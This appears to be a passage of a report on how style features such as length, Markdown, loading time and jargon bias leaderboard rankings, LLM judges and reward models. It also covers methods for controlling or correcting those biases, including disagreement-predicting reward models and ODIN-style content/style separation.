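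Some public rankings now control for style. LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example of a style-controlled leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and loading time. Before correction, an answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other answer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

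The next table gives some of the ranks with no control, with one control at a time and with all three. Models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
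| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

These models are now old, but the table shows how much rankings can depend on the choice of controls. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled only for Markdown, but was ninth again with all three controls.

### When style carries quality

Style control can remove credit that a system deserves. If system B's replies are longer because they mention the 14-day limit for sale goods, the extra length is useful to customers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. They call their analysis observational and propose randomised trials to isolate the effects of length and formatting.

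Loading time is an even clearer case. People tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason for longer are slower and sometimes answer better, as the thinking versions of Claude did on harder questions in the same data. Controlling for loading time removes part of the credit for those better answers.

A researcher can test whether formatting improves an answer by showing people the same content with and without it. Soumik (2026) did this on a small scale in *Judging the Judges*. Two annotators, including Soumik, compared 30 pairs of answers, each pair presenting the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of five LLM judges preferred Markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it in 53%.

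Soumik concludes that the four judges were biased and weren't just responding to better readability. The comparison supports this for the judges near 97%, but it includes only 60 human verdicts. The true figure for people could be from about 44% to 70%, and a different pair of annotators might have had different tastes. These two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce.

A larger test had the opposite result for lists. In the 100 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to test list formatting, the human majority usually preferred the list version, about as often as the reward models did. These people clearly liked lists, although taking the majority of three verdicts makes a mild preference look stronger.

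The value of formatting also depends on the subject. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference for or against it in creative writing. Headings and lists may help a reader follow a calculation but interrupt a story. A single Markdown term averages over subjects, so it can correct too much for one and too little for another.

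A ranking without style control measures which answers reviewers prefer overall, while one with style control estimates their preference apart from features such as length. A buyer may need both, but neither measures accuracy. If reviewers overlook a wrong deadline in an answer, adjusting for length won't correct their error.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues used reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, to detect some of the disagreement among annotators. One version predicts an average and a spread. Reviewers are likely to disagree over two answers with similar averages and wide spreads.

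To train the model, the researchers used every annotator's verdict and assigned each kind of verdict a range of score differences. A difference of less than 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The model learns score averages and spreads that reproduce the mix of verdicts on each pair.

On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.62 at detecting divided preferences, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority verdicts. The two models were about equally good at predicting which answer people preferred (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, the best detection score was 0.65, from a version that predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5. That version predicted preferences slightly less well than the best standard model (65.9% against 68.3%).

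A score of 0.65 means that, given one pair that divided annotators and one on which they agreed, the model identifies the divided pair 65% of the time. A developer could use this weak filter to give less weight to choices that depend on taste, but it would also give less weight to some pairs that divided annotators because one had spotted a mistake. The method also needs several verdicts on each training pair, which many companies don't collect.

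### Training against named style biases

A developer who knows which features a reward model weights too heavily can train it to weight them less. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their extra training pairs by taking existing pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon and rewriting the rejected answer to add it.

With this training, the models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattering agreement. The models' preference for lists had already been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery weaker, so the training pushed them too far.

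The method trains the model to penalize a feature without training it to recognize when the feature is appropriate. A doctor may need a technical term that a patient wouldn't understand, but none of the added examples reward using it. Developers can reduce this risk by first measuring people's preferences and then correcting only the features that the model overvalues.

Another approach trains the reward model to score content and style separately, then discards the style scores. Yang and colleagues adapted a 2024 method called ODIN to do this for descriptions of emotions in video clips. The total reward was the sum of a content score, a length score and a score for the system that wrote the description. Training penalised any correlation between the content score and either length or the system's usual win rate.

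The separation worked, since both correlations fell below 0.1. But the text-only model's content score then predicted people's choices at about chance level (50.5 out of 100, compared with 61.3 without the penalty). On the pairs where people had preferred the usually weaker system, its score rose from 26.6 to 52.9, which is also close to chance.

The model may have learned almost nothing except who wrote each description. Or, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the penalty may have removed real quality along with style, because the better systems also had a recognisable way of writing. Testing the content score on pairs written by the same system, where one description is plainly false, would help distinguish the two explanations.
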